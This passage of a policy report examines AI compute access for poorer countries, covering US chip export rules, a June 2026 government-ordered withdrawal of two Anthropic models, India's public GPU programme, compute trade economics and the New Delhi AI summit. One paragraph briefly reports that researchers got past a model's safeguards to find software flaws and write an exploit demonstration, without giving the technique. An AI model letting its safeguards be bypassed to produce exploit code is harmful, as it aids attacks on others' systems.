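For most poor countries, money was by far the tighter limit. At roughly $25,000 per H100, 50,000 chips would cost $1.25 billion, excluding buildings, cooling and electricity. If Rwanda had spent its whole five-year AI budget of $76.5 million on H100s, it could have bought about 3,060, or roughly 610 a year. At that rate, one Rwandan buyer could have received all of them under the small-order exemption, without a licence and without counting against the national cap.

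The Global Fund would not have reached the caps either. With its full $3 billion, it could rent 28,500 GPUs for four years, a little over half the number the rule allowed Lesotho alone.

Caps could have mattered in countries with the money and ambition to host data centres, such as India, Brazil, Malaysia and the Gulf states. They might also have hurt poorer neighbours, because a ministry that rents compute from a regional centre pays more if that centre can't get chips. American cloud companies with approved status could have filled the gap, but the ministry would then have depended on them even more.

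DR Congo, Haiti, Somalia and South Sudan had very little money and were also almost entirely barred from receiving AI chips, so even a donor would have needed a licence that officials normally refused. A fund for the poorest countries has to address this restriction before it orders any hardware. It could ask for an exemption for small public clusters, or pay for remote access to machines elsewhere.

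### From caps to complete packages

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the AI diffusion rule, told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. In July, Trump signed an order to promote exports of the American "full stack" of AI technology as a single package. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* says the aim is for the world to adopt American AI technologies, "standards, and governance models". Buyers would therefore be expected to adopt American approaches to AI governance along with the technology.

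Groups of companies put together a package and ask the US government to endorse it. In its 2026 call for proposals, the International Trade Administration offered endorsed packages possible priority in diplomatic support and licensing, along with referrals for financing, but guaranteed none of these. The companies still have to find a customer, and a government such as Malawi's would need to raise the money or borrow it.

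*Promoting the Stack*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, describes the programme as in some ways an alternative to Biden's framework. It suggests that faster licences may be among the programme's most valuable benefits, which would make it most attractive for sales to countries that need licences. Faster licences would help Rwanda very little, because its obstacle is price.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, want Washington to use the programme for foreign policy and not merely to approve deals that companies would have made anyway. Their criticism applies especially to poor countries, because companies left to themselves mostly make deals with customers who can pay. Cheap loans for a university cluster in Accra, with training for the people who would test models on it, would give the United States some influence there and give the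 university support that the market doesn't provide.

### The chip rules in force since November 2026

The promised replacement for Biden's rule took 18 months. Ten days after Trump took office, the law firm Gibson Dunn predicted in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) that the concerns behind the rule would continue to motivate Trump's officials. They did still fear diversion to China, even after the caps were gone.

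The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally removes most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights, and requires licences to export advanced chips to five more countries, all members of the Group of 77: Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. It also restores older licence requirements for several other groups of countries, including Egypt, Pakistan and Oman (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Most African and Latin American countries are on none of these lists, so they formally face fewer restrictions than they would have under Biden.

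American companies can still send chips to their own operations in the five countries without a licence, as long as the exporter reports the sale. Amazon could therefore equip a data centre in São Paulo more easily than a Brazilian company could equip one in the same city. The new rule encourages Brazilians to rent from American firms and makes it harder for Brazil to reduce its dependence in the computing layer, as its ambassador might have hoped to do. Renting still gives Brazilians access to compute, which matters more to a start-up than to the ambassador.

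The rule also covers rented compute. Chinese companies that can't import the best chips can use them remotely in other countries, and the Commerce Department wanted to stop this (the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)). Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies from China or other embargoed countries. Data centres linked into one system count together. Those already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

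Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described the result as significantly more scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres. This will affect Oman's plans for data-centre hubs. Oman can still rent computing power to Kenya and Bangladesh, but if it also wants large Chinese customers, it needs the US government's permission for the chips. A smaller hub that cannot attract Chinese money may never be built, and its poorer neighbours would lose a possible supplier.

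The five countries can object until 19 January 2027, when the public comment period ends. Whatever they write, they have reason to expect more changes. A July 2026 analysis in Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, argued that policy swings between strict and lax because controls are costly to the companies on which American leadership depends. Companies can hire lawyers to follow each change, but a ministry that needs three years to plan, finance and build a data centre may find that the rules have changed twice before the chips arrive.

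### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

A government can cut off access to an AI model in an evening, whereas chips take weeks to ship. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which runs on the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for cyber defence. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter three days later that required a licence before any foreigner anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model.

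The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday. *License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off Fable and Mythos for everyone, including Americans. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

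The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got it to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. The models it tested included Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that an American export order can't switch off.

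Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but it added a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and it said government testers found its safeguards extraordinarily strong. The department allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July, when Anthropic and the government were still discussing when Anthropic's foreign partners could regain access to Mythos 5.

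Most users abroad lost little. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few hospitals or ministries could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models kept working. But some businesses reported damage. HSF Kramer describes a lawsuit by Legion, a legal technology company that said its business was significantly affected when its Canadian teams lost access. Canada had been one of Biden's 18 favoured allies, but that status did not protect users there.

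The next order of this kind might affect only foreigners. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship, which HSF Kramer presumes was meant to help it comply. If Anthropic can tell which users are American, they could keep access to a model while everyone else loses it. The US government would then have less reason to lift the order quickly, because few of those complaining would be American voters.

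Nationality is also a poor measure of danger. A criminal in Ohio could use a jailbroken model as easily as one in Lagos, and under a ban on foreign users, a Nigerian bank's security team would lose a tool it might need against both. If Fable 5 had been too dangerous for foreigners, the government should have wanted it shut off for Americans too, which happened by accident. Anthropic accepted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a transparent process set out in law.

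This episode is the best evidence so far for Algeria's argument about dependency. A national cluster or a contract with a cloud company outside the United States would have let a ministry run an open-weight model while Fable 5 was unavailable. The cluster would not have restored access to Fable 5 itself, because Anthropic keeps the weights. A government can get most of this protection cheaply by making sure its important services work with at least two models, one of them open-weight.

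### An unpublished licensing system

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models before release. According to IAPS, the government would have access to a model for up to 30 days and then help choose which partners got it early. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. But on 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It opened the model to everyone only after officials reportedly approved in July.

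Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing in practice. The organisation firmly opposes Trump, and much of the article is about abuse of power at home, but the central argument doesn't depend on that. A company that has seen a competitor lose its best product in 90 minutes will find it hard to refuse a voluntary review.

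Officials reportedly finished the detailed framework in August 2026 but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare that October, Conner (2026) listed some of what outsiders still didn't know: which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests judging the framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could tell how it works. That list omits foreign governments, although their citizens use the same models.

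*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that the decision about who may use these models is quietly moving out of public political debate. Developing countries had little say in that decision before, but they could at least read a company's terms and compare prices, whereas they can't negotiate over a rule they aren't allowed to see.

Conner's question about foreign governments may matter most for safety. Britain's AI Security Institute was among the organisations that tested Fable 5's safeguards before its release. If the framework stops the institute from getting such access to models, or delays it until after launch, the institute will know less about new American models and have less to pass on to others. A Kenyan regulator who hopes to rely on British test results therefore needs the answer as much as the British government does.

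## India's public computing programme and the cost of building at home

The cap of 50,000 H100s in Biden's rule would probably not, by itself, have stopped India from building its public pool of about 38,000 GPUs. The programme is a good test of the claim, often made in Geneva, that compute brings development. India's ministers have told parliament the programme's planned spending and some of its results.

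### Private chips at a public price

In March 2024 the Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of ₹103.7 billion over five years (about $1.2 billion at 87 rupees to the dollar). *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a written answer to parliament from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, lists ₹45.6 billion of this, or 44%, for compute. Another ₹19.7 billion is for developing Indian models, ₹19.4 billion for start-up finance and ₹2 billion for datasets. "Safe & Trusted AI" gets ₹205 million, which is 0.2% of the total and a fifth of the allowance for overheads and contingency.

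The plan gave compute 223 times as much money as safety. The government could have doubled the safety budget by moving less than half a percent of the compute money but evidently saw little need to, so the gap isn't good evidence that compute crowded out safety. The first eight safety projects dealt with matters such as bias in health care, privacy and tools for auditing algorithms. Judging by their titles, none was mainly about losing control of advanced systems.

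Spending has been much lower than planned. The government budgeted ₹20 billion for the Mission in the financial year 2025–26 and later cut the estimate to ₹8 billion, according to *India AI Mission* (2026) by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank. The government set aside ₹10 billion for the following year. By 9 February 2026, the agency that runs the Mission had received only ₹4 billion, or 3.9% of the five-year total, according to another parliamentary answer, reported by the technology site veda.ng.

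The government could announce 38,000 GPUs after spending so little because it doesn't buy most of them. It asks companies to bid an hourly price for each type of chip. The lowest bid becomes the standard price, and other companies can join by matching or beating it. The ministry described this system in *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025), when companies had offered 14,517 GPUs against a target of 10,000. The suppliers include Jio, Tata Communications and Yotta, large Indian firms that finance the chips and run the data centres themselves.

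By March 2026 the IndiaAI Mission had onboarded 38,231 GPUs, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). "Onboarded", the government's usual word, means that a supplier has committed a GPU to the scheme, whether or not anyone is using it.

Users of the programme rent computing power from Indian suppliers. This protects them from changes to a foreign cloud company's terms, but the suppliers still buy their chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, so an American export order could stop the next delivery.

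### Applying for an allocation

Start-ups, small firms, universities, students and government bodies can all apply. Applicants register online with an official identity, upload proof of eligibility, and submit a short proposal listing the hardware they need, according to the Centre for Society and Policy (2026), a research centre at the Indian Institute of Science that had support from Amazon's cloud business for this work.

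Requests at the full bid price for up to 5,000 GPU-hours and 50 GPUs can go through quickly. Researchers with a modest publication record get automatic approval if GPUs are available. Students and younger academics need an endorsement from an authorised institution, and start-ups need one from a government start-up centre.

Applicants who want more, or who want any subsidy, cannot use the fast route and must wait for a committee. The committee considers the project's clarity, national importance and social value, as well as the team's experience, and can cover up to 40% of the bill. A student who needs the subsidy for a small project therefore goes through the same committee as a company that wants thousands of chips.

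### The price of one training run

The government advertises an average subsidised price of ₹65 per GPU-hour. *Democratising AI in India* (2026), from the government's press office, PIB, describes this as nearly a third of the global average. Few people training a large model would pay so little, because the average includes weaker chips. An H100 costs ₹92 an hour after subsidy, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission* (2025). This matches PIB's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025), which lists ₹153 as the lowest on-demand bid for an H100; 40% off that is ₹92.

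A university adapting an open-weight model to a regional language might need eight H100s for a week, or 1,344 GPU-hours. A start-up with a larger project might need 64 H100s for 30 days, or 46,080 GPU-hours, and could use the monthly rate of ₹134.10 per GPU-hour. For comparison, India's technology minister put the world price at $2.50 to $3 an hour, according to Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates*.

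| Training run | At $3 an hour abroad | At the Indian bid price | After a 40% subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s for 7 days | ₹351,000 ($4,030) | ₹206,000 ($2,360) | ₹123,000 ($1,420) |
| 64 H100s for 30 days | ₹12.0 million ($138,000) | ₹6.2 million ($71,000) | ₹3.7 million ($43,000) |

In both cases the bidding saves more than the subsidy. The university would save about ₹145,000 by using an Indian supplier at the full bid price, and the subsidy would take off another ₹82,000, or about $950. If the foreign price were $2.50, the bidding would still save slightly more. Other governments might find this the most useful part of the scheme, because running an auction costs very little. But an auction needs enough companies willing to bid, and India had 19 in the first round.

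The table leaves out the cost of preparing data and paying engineers. Most teams also need several attempts before a model works, and five one-week runs would cost the university about ₹617,000 with the subsidy. Many departments could afford that much, so the scheme removes price as a serious obstacle for projects of this size.

The programme is less good at giving users a firm schedule. Abhijeet Kate, a consultant interviewed in *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026), said a seven-day cap on leases created "real operational risk" for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model. The university's run would just fit within the cap, but if it crashed on the sixth day, the team might have to rejoin the queue.

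### Idle chips and waiting lists

Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much of the pool is in use. The Centre for Society and Policy found that users had been allocated 22,754 GPUs by November 2025, about two thirds of the pool at the time. Veda.ng repeats much lower figures from the *Economic Times*, an Indian newspaper, which cited an official letter to suppliers. Companies had committed 33,099 GPUs, of which the government had assigned 12,638 and users were running only 7,418. The two counts may come from different dates or use different definitions, but in both, thousands of GPUs had no user.

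In October 2026, a senior official said in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now." The government was therefore likely to encourage suppliers to sell spare capacity abroad.

Two weeks later the same newspaper, Business Standard, described an acute shortage in *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026). Founders said they waited three or four months for GPUs, and an investor said a whole engineering team could lose a quarter of a year this way. Sheetal Lalwani, a co-founder of the payments company Juspay, said he wanted to spend more on GPUs but couldn't get them allocated.

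Both accounts can be true, because India has a surplus of some chips but a shortage of the chips some of these companies need, on the terms they need. The robotics company CynLr was waiting for cards it had ordered. Juspay wants to run models year-round on machines it controls, so a seven-day lease is useless to it. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh that much of the pool is better suited to running models than to training the largest ones. He also complained of past breakdowns at AIRAWAT, a public supercomputer, and said that building compute "is the easy part".

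The government now plans to take on more of the risk. In the latest bidding round, for 10,000 more GPUs, it intends to buy five years of GPU time from the winners and allocate it as applications arrive. Suppliers will like this, and so will users who need to plan ahead. But buying every hour of 10,000 GPUs for five years at ₹115 an hour, the average bid price in earlier rounds, would cost about ₹50 billion, more than the Mission's whole compute budget. If the chips then stood idle, taxpayers would bear the loss instead of suppliers such as Jio or Tata.

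### The models and the companies behind them

By August 2026 the government had chosen 20 proposals for Indian models, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Several of these models already exist. Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, has released language models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Gnani.ai has a speech-to-speech model, BharatGen has multilingual models, and Avataar AI has a model that generates video.

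The news site ThePrint counted 304 subsidy approvals in October 2026, according to Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan's *India Wants AI Champions,Where is Its AI Industry?* Builders of large general models had 16 of the approvals and 83% of the ₹12.75 billion in promised subsidies. Researchers, students and fellows shared 0.8%, and some researchers received ₹18, about the price of a packet of biscuits.

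Some concentration makes sense because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together for months. A government that gave every applicant ten GPUs would get no large models. For this reason, Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India told Singh that chips should be concentrated on a few deserving players. But the researchers' share, 0.8%, is so small that the committee could have tripled it by taking 2% from the model builders. Subbarao would give researchers who work on Indian languages and on safety a basic allocation with as little paperwork as possible. This would take very little compute, and the programme would then directly support safety research.

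Computing for Sarvam's large model cost ₹2.47 billion, about $28 million, for 4,096 H100s over six months, according to press reports cited by Veda.ng. That is about 18 million GPU-hours at ₹137 each. ANI reports that the government had sanctioned 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, a total that presumably leaves out Sarvam's block. The subsidy was reportedly ₹987 million, or 40%, although Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models* had reported earlier that such companies would pay nothing. In return, the state may receive 1% to 2% of the company, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. That seems fair, because the public would get back some of what it paid if Sarvam becomes valuable.

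In November 2026 Sarvam announced a service that would run open-weight models, including several from China, for customers. Critics asked why a company with subsidised chips was selling access to foreign models. The government denied any misuse of its support, and Sarvam said the service ran on GPUs it had bought with private money (Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026)). Sarvam most likely launched the service because some customers prefer the Chinese models. The Takshashila Institution had noted that the best models for reasoning still came from American and Chinese laboratories. India's spending has produced engineers who can train a 105-billion-parameter model and companies that can host other people's models, which is useful, but customers can still choose a foreign model when it works better.

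The programme supports the claim that cheap compute leads to national models, but so far it gives little evidence on whether those models lead to development. The minister told parliament that hackathons and innovation challenges had led to 62 prototypes and that public bodies had put 20 AI tools into use. He did not report how many people used them or whether patients, farmers or pupils were better off.

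### Chips, data and electricity

Some Indian critics accept the aim but think the money went to the wrong things. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues for spending more on data, which has 2% of the budget. Companies all over the world compete to make computing cheaper and will do so whether or not India pays them, but nobody else is likely to collect good text and speech in India's smaller languages. A dataset also keeps its value longer than a chip.

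This argument is partly about bargaining power. India can't match the United States in chips, but it has 22 officially recognised languages and hundreds of others, and foreign developers who want Indian customers need data in them. A government that controlled good datasets could trade them for compute or early access to models. Self-sufficiency in chips would cost far more. PIB puts the budget of India's separate semiconductor programme at ₹760 billion, seven times that of the IndiaAI Mission. Three of the programme's 12 approved projects had started commercial production by August 2026, but the minister did not claim that any would make leading AI chips.

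Sahdev is probably right about data and too confident about compute. The cost of a given level of AI ability does fall over time, but that didn't help the companies that lost three months in 2026 waiting for GPUs. CynLr's founder said prices for industrial chips sometimes doubled or tripled. Subbarao was more moderate, telling Singh that "50,000 H100s will not save you" without enough text in Indian languages to train on, which is an argument for funding both data and compute.

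Data centres also need electricity and usually water. India's cloud data centres have a capacity of about 1,280 megawatts, which the Press Information Bureau expects to grow four- or fivefold by 2030. The government says electricity supply is growing much faster. India added 44.5 gigawatts of renewable capacity in 2025 and plans to raise nuclear capacity from 8.8 to 22.4 gigawatts by 2031–32.

This is a good answer for the country as a whole, but a weaker one for particular cities. A solar farm produces nothing at night, when a data centre still needs nearly full power, and extra capacity in a distant desert doesn't help if the lines into Mumbai are full. Mumbai and neighbouring Navi Mumbai have more than a quarter of the country's live data-centre capacity. Rajesh Chhabra of Acronis, a data-protection company, warned Singh that power supply and unreliable grids could become as serious a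 constraint as the GPU shortage. *Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets*, from the World Bank's private-sector arm, IFC, also calls for coordinated grid upgrades.

PIB's account omits cooling water. Bengaluru and Chennai, which together have about a third of India's data-centre capacity, have both had severe water shortages in recent years. Operators can choose cooling systems that use less water, but these often use more electricity, so the government has to consider water and electricity use together. It could at least require data centres that receive public money to report how much water they use.

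### Why cheap electricity rarely wins customers

Many poorer countries have cheap hydropower or gas, and some hope to use it to export computing. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026), a World Bank working paper, uses a trade model of 85 countries to test whether they could.

The model starts with the cost of producing an hour of computing in each country, including hardware, electricity and the data centre. Lokshin corrects for energy subsidies, which can make power look cheaper than it is. He then adds the cost of serving a customer abroad. He treats network delay as a loss in transit, so a distant seller has to send more to deliver the same amount. He also adds a "sovereignty premium" for buyers who distrust the seller's government and so act as if the service cost more than its listed price. Buyers choose the cheapest supplier after these additions, up to the limit of what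 each country can produce.

Hardware makes up about 90% of the production cost, and a GPU costs about the same everywhere, so production costs differ by only 12% to 20% between countries even though their electricity prices vary.

Higher financing costs alone can cancel that advantage. Lokshin compares large companies from rich countries with local operators in developing countries whose lenders and investors demand a return ten percentage points higher. He finds that this adds about $0.29 to each GPU-hour, roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the 20 cheapest producers. As a rough check, ten extra percentage points on a $25,000 chip come to $2,500 a year, or about $0.29 for each of the year's 8,760 hours.

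An hour of computing might cost $2 in a rich country and 15% less, or $1.70, in a poor one with cheap power. Higher financing costs could then raise the poor country's price to $1.99. If a German hospital worries about that country's courts or data laws and treats the service as 5% more expensive, the effective price becomes $2.09, and the hospital buys from the rich country. These prices are only illustrative, but in Lokshin's full model, developing countries also lose nearly all their potential exports to OECD countries once he includes distrust.

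Investment so far fits the model reasonably well. Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer of the 85, but it has only 5 megawatts of capacity and almost no foreign investment in data centres. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most such investment among developing economies, although their costs are only average. However, these countries also have large domestic markets, which would attract data centres even without computing exports.

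The result depends on how much distrust Lokshin assumes, and trust is much harder to measure than the price of electricity. His model is also about exports. A Kyrgyz ministry that wants to keep patient records at home doesn't need a German buyer's trust, and distrust of foreign suppliers might even be its reason for building. For a country that wants compute for its own use, the main lesson is that a development bank guarantee that lowered the interest rate could save more than a discount on electricity.

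India's plan to buy GPU time for five years works in a similar way. A supplier with a guaranteed customer is a safer borrower, and an official told Business Standard that the plan should help suppliers attract investors. The plan will do less for their exports, because foreign customers will pay commercial rates and may still prefer a supplier they know.

### Africa's demand in GPU-hours

Most African governments couldn't copy India's auction on their own because they don't have 19 companies ready to bid. Whether they should build their own data centres instead depends on how many chips they need, what the chips cost and who would use them. It is hard to find an African data centre for which all three are public. Lokshin counts Kenya among the countries with billion-dollar data-centre investments, but that sum doesn't show how many AI chips are running there or who uses them.

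The best available figures are for demand. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Shikoh Gitau, founder of an African technology company, estimated that Africa needs 2.5 million GPU-hours a year and has access to about 5% of that (Digital Watch, *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access*, 2026). Africa would therefore need about 285 GPUs running all year, and has access to the equivalent of about 14.

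At $3 an hour, 2.5 million GPU-hours would cost $7.5 million a year. Britain commits more than that each year to AI for development, and Sarvam's block of 18 million GPU-hours was about seven times as large. Either African compute needs are much cheaper to meet than the talks in Geneva suggested, or Gitau's estimate is narrow. It probably covers researchers and developers who could start work soon, and leaves out what hospitals, banks and ministries would use if AI became common. Demand would also grow once people had access, as her projection of 7.5 million hours over three years may imply.

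Even a low estimate is useful in negotiations, because a donor can accept or reject it. Gitau said she was discussing 1.5 million GPU-hours with the UN Development Programme in Italy. If she gets them, they would meet more than half of her estimate for a year and would not require a new building.

She also ranked countries by how ready they were for investment. Nigeria had the highest demand for compute because of its many internet users and active online trade, but it had problems with power supply and institutions. Renting machines elsewhere would bring Nigerian developers results sooner than a data centre that loses power. In the same session, Martin Tisné, the founder of Current AI, which funds AI in the public interest, warned against "white elephant" data centres that stand half empty because nobody has the data, models or skills to use them. India's idle GPUs suggest that this risk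 exists even in a country with far more engineers.

Shaun Seow, who runs a network of Asian donors, said sharing compute is impractical because signals between India and Indonesia take 50 to 100 milliseconds. That delay matters for some live services, such as controlling machines or handling rapid conversation, but it hardly affects a training run that lasts a week. An African university could therefore rent distant computers for training and keep a few nearby for daily use.

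### Adopt first, or build first

David Grigorian argues against expensive national programmes in the Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*. Many developing countries already have high public debt, and governments often don't know the full cost of their AI industrial policies. They could instead improve governance and make it easier for businesses to use existing AI productively. Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan took a similar view at an event described in Policy Magazine's *AI and the Global Majority*. He expects the real gains to come from "adoption and diffusion", and the magazine concludes that poorer countries would be foolish to join the race for the largest model.

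For the poorest countries, building a model at home is hard to justify on cost. Malawi couldn't afford a project like Sarvam's without giving up something its people need more. If a clinic can already use a good model by phone, a national model that arrives in three years and works less well is a poor use of the health budget.

Opponents reply that adoption leaves the important decisions to others. Vilas Dhar, who runs an American foundation that funds AI projects, said in New Delhi that "AI diffusion" sounded like trickle-down economics, the idea that wealth at the top will eventually reach everyone. Saurabh Garg, the Indian official who chaired the summit's group on sharing AI resources, said most countries wanted agency in AI as well as access to it. The National (2026) said a country can't download AI capacity or buy it ready-made, because it requires data centres, stable power and institutions.

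The strongest form of this reply is that successful adoption can itself create a need for compute, because of how AI services are priced. Adoption looks cheap at first because the supplier sets the price and wants customers. Lalwani told Business Standard that the allowances in fixed-price subscriptions had already fallen to a fifth of their peak. OpenAI and Anthropic also charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, so the bill grows with every new user. A GPU, by contrast, costs the same each hour however many questions it processes. A ministry with millions of citizens using its AI service may therefore find it cheaper to run an open-weight model on rented or owned chips.

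Renting first can still make sense for the ministry, because it can't know how many chips it needs until people use the service, and paying by the token for a year is a cheap way to find out. It should avoid contracts and software that make it hard to leave the provider, and train a few engineers who can run an open-weight model later. A large country with many companies and languages, such as India or Brazil, has good reason to start on compute earlier, but India's experience suggests that even these countries should ask users what they want before ordering another 10,000 GPUs.

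Adoption has its own safety problem, which gets less attention than idle data centres. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan report that criminals now sell collections of prompts and answers stolen from companies that run AI models, for about $1,000 per terabyte. Some of these contain passwords for software projects and the network addresses of banks' central systems. They say India has no mature security standard for such companies and few products for testing them. A government that rents or adopts therefore still needs people who can check its suppliers. India's whole safety budget would pay for 254 H100s for a year at the subsidised price, but these checks depend mostly on skilled staff, who may be harder to find than the chips.

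## The New Delhi summit of February 2026

India hosted the fourth international AI summit in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026, nearly two years into its national AI programme. No developing country had hosted one before. The first summit had been about the dangers of AI, and India wanted this one to be about who gets to use AI and what they gain.

The event also looked very different from the closed meeting at Bletchley Park. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), by participants from the American think tank Brookings, put attendance at 300,000 and called the event "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the research centre Carnegie India, put attendance at about 600,000 and counted 22 heads of state or government.

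### From safety to impact

The hosts' word for their subject was "impact". Before the summit, the Press Information Bureau said they wanted to shape AI into measurable outcomes across economies. They organised the programme around three themes, which they called sutras (people, planet and progress), and seven pillars, or chakras. Each pillar had a working group that India chaired with foreign co-chairs, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*. The groups covered:

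- economic growth and social good
- democratising AI resources
- science
- human capital, meaning skills and jobs
- inclusion for social empowerment
- resilience, innovation and efficiency
- safe and trusted AI

Safety was the only subject of the 2023 summit, but it was one of seven subjects in New Delhi. Compute came under "democratising AI resources", in a group that Saurabh Garg chaired with Kenya and Egypt and that included more than 30 countries. Singh and Garg (2026) report in *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?* that these countries raised concerns about the concentration of compute, poor access to good data and dependence on foreign platforms. Delegates in Geneva raised similar concerns five months later.

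The group had about three months. The India AI Impact Summit Secretariat scheduled its first meeting for 6 November 2025, and on 10 February officials in Brussels sent EU governments a revised draft of the summit's declaration. That draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), matches the final text almost word for word. Negotiators had therefore settled nearly all of the wording before ministers met in New Delhi.

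### What governments agreed to

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the New Delhi Declaration with its list of endorsers. In the first section after the preamble, which covers resources, governments "recognize the importance of enhancing the affordability of and access to AI resources", which they consider critical for all countries to develop and use AI. They don't specify who should do this, by when or at whose expense.

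The Declaration does not use the word "compute". "AI resources" presumably includes it, given what Garg's group discussed, but the phrase also covers data, models and perhaps training, so a government could act on this sentence by publishing a dataset. The UN resolutions of 2024 and 2025 had named computing, so the first summit in a developing country produced a text that was vaguer on compute than the UN's.

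The New Delhi Declaration also omits the word "safety". Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in the Seoul text, six in the Paris statement and none in this one. The summit had a working group on "safe and trusted AI", but the corresponding section of the Declaration is on "Secure and Trusted AI". The group had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared store of testing tools for the Global South. The Declaration has a "Trusted AI Commons", which is very likely the same proposal renamed.

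In that section, governments recognise the importance of security, voluntary industry-led measures, technical solutions, and policies "that enable innovation" while promoting the public interest. They do not mention loss of control, biological weapons or testing before release.

The verbs are weak throughout. Governments "recognize" something six times and "take note" of something six times. Taking note of a document means acknowledging that it exists without approving it. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in fewer than a thousand words. Two phrases come closest to a promise, though either would be hard to break. Governments "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity, and they "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations".

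At Bletchley Park, governments resolved to sustain their cooperation on frontier risk, and a smaller group agreed on a plan for testing. The New Delhi summit produced nothing comparable on access to compute. The Declaration is much weaker on safety than its predecessor, but India obtained no firm commitments on access in exchange.

### Who endorsed it

Reports differ on the number of endorsers, mostly because governments kept joining. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from India's state broadcaster, gave 88 on 21 February. The count reached 91 when Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, according to New Kerala's *91 Nations Unite Under New Delhi AI Declaration*. The ministry's list has 92 entries: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Some later accounts wrongly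 give the total as 92 countries.

The New Delhi summit involved more than three times as many countries as the one at Bletchley Park. Ten of them were on the UN's list of least developed countries, compared with only Rwanda at Bletchley. China, Russia, Iran, Ukraine and the United States all endorsed the same text.

The list is less representative of the Global South than the hosts' language suggests. Only 42 of the 90 endorsing countries belong to the Group of 77 and China, and about two thirds of that coalition did not endorse. Algeria, Nigeria, Pakistan and South Africa are absent, although Nigeria had signed the Bletchley and Paris texts. Some countries were added late, which suggests that slow paperwork explains some of the absences, and nothing in the text would obviously have offended these governments.

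### A charter and a library of examples

The Declaration refers to several documents from the working groups. The main one on access is the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework that aims to promote access to "foundational AI resources", support innovation that suits local needs, and strengthen resilient AI ecosystems.

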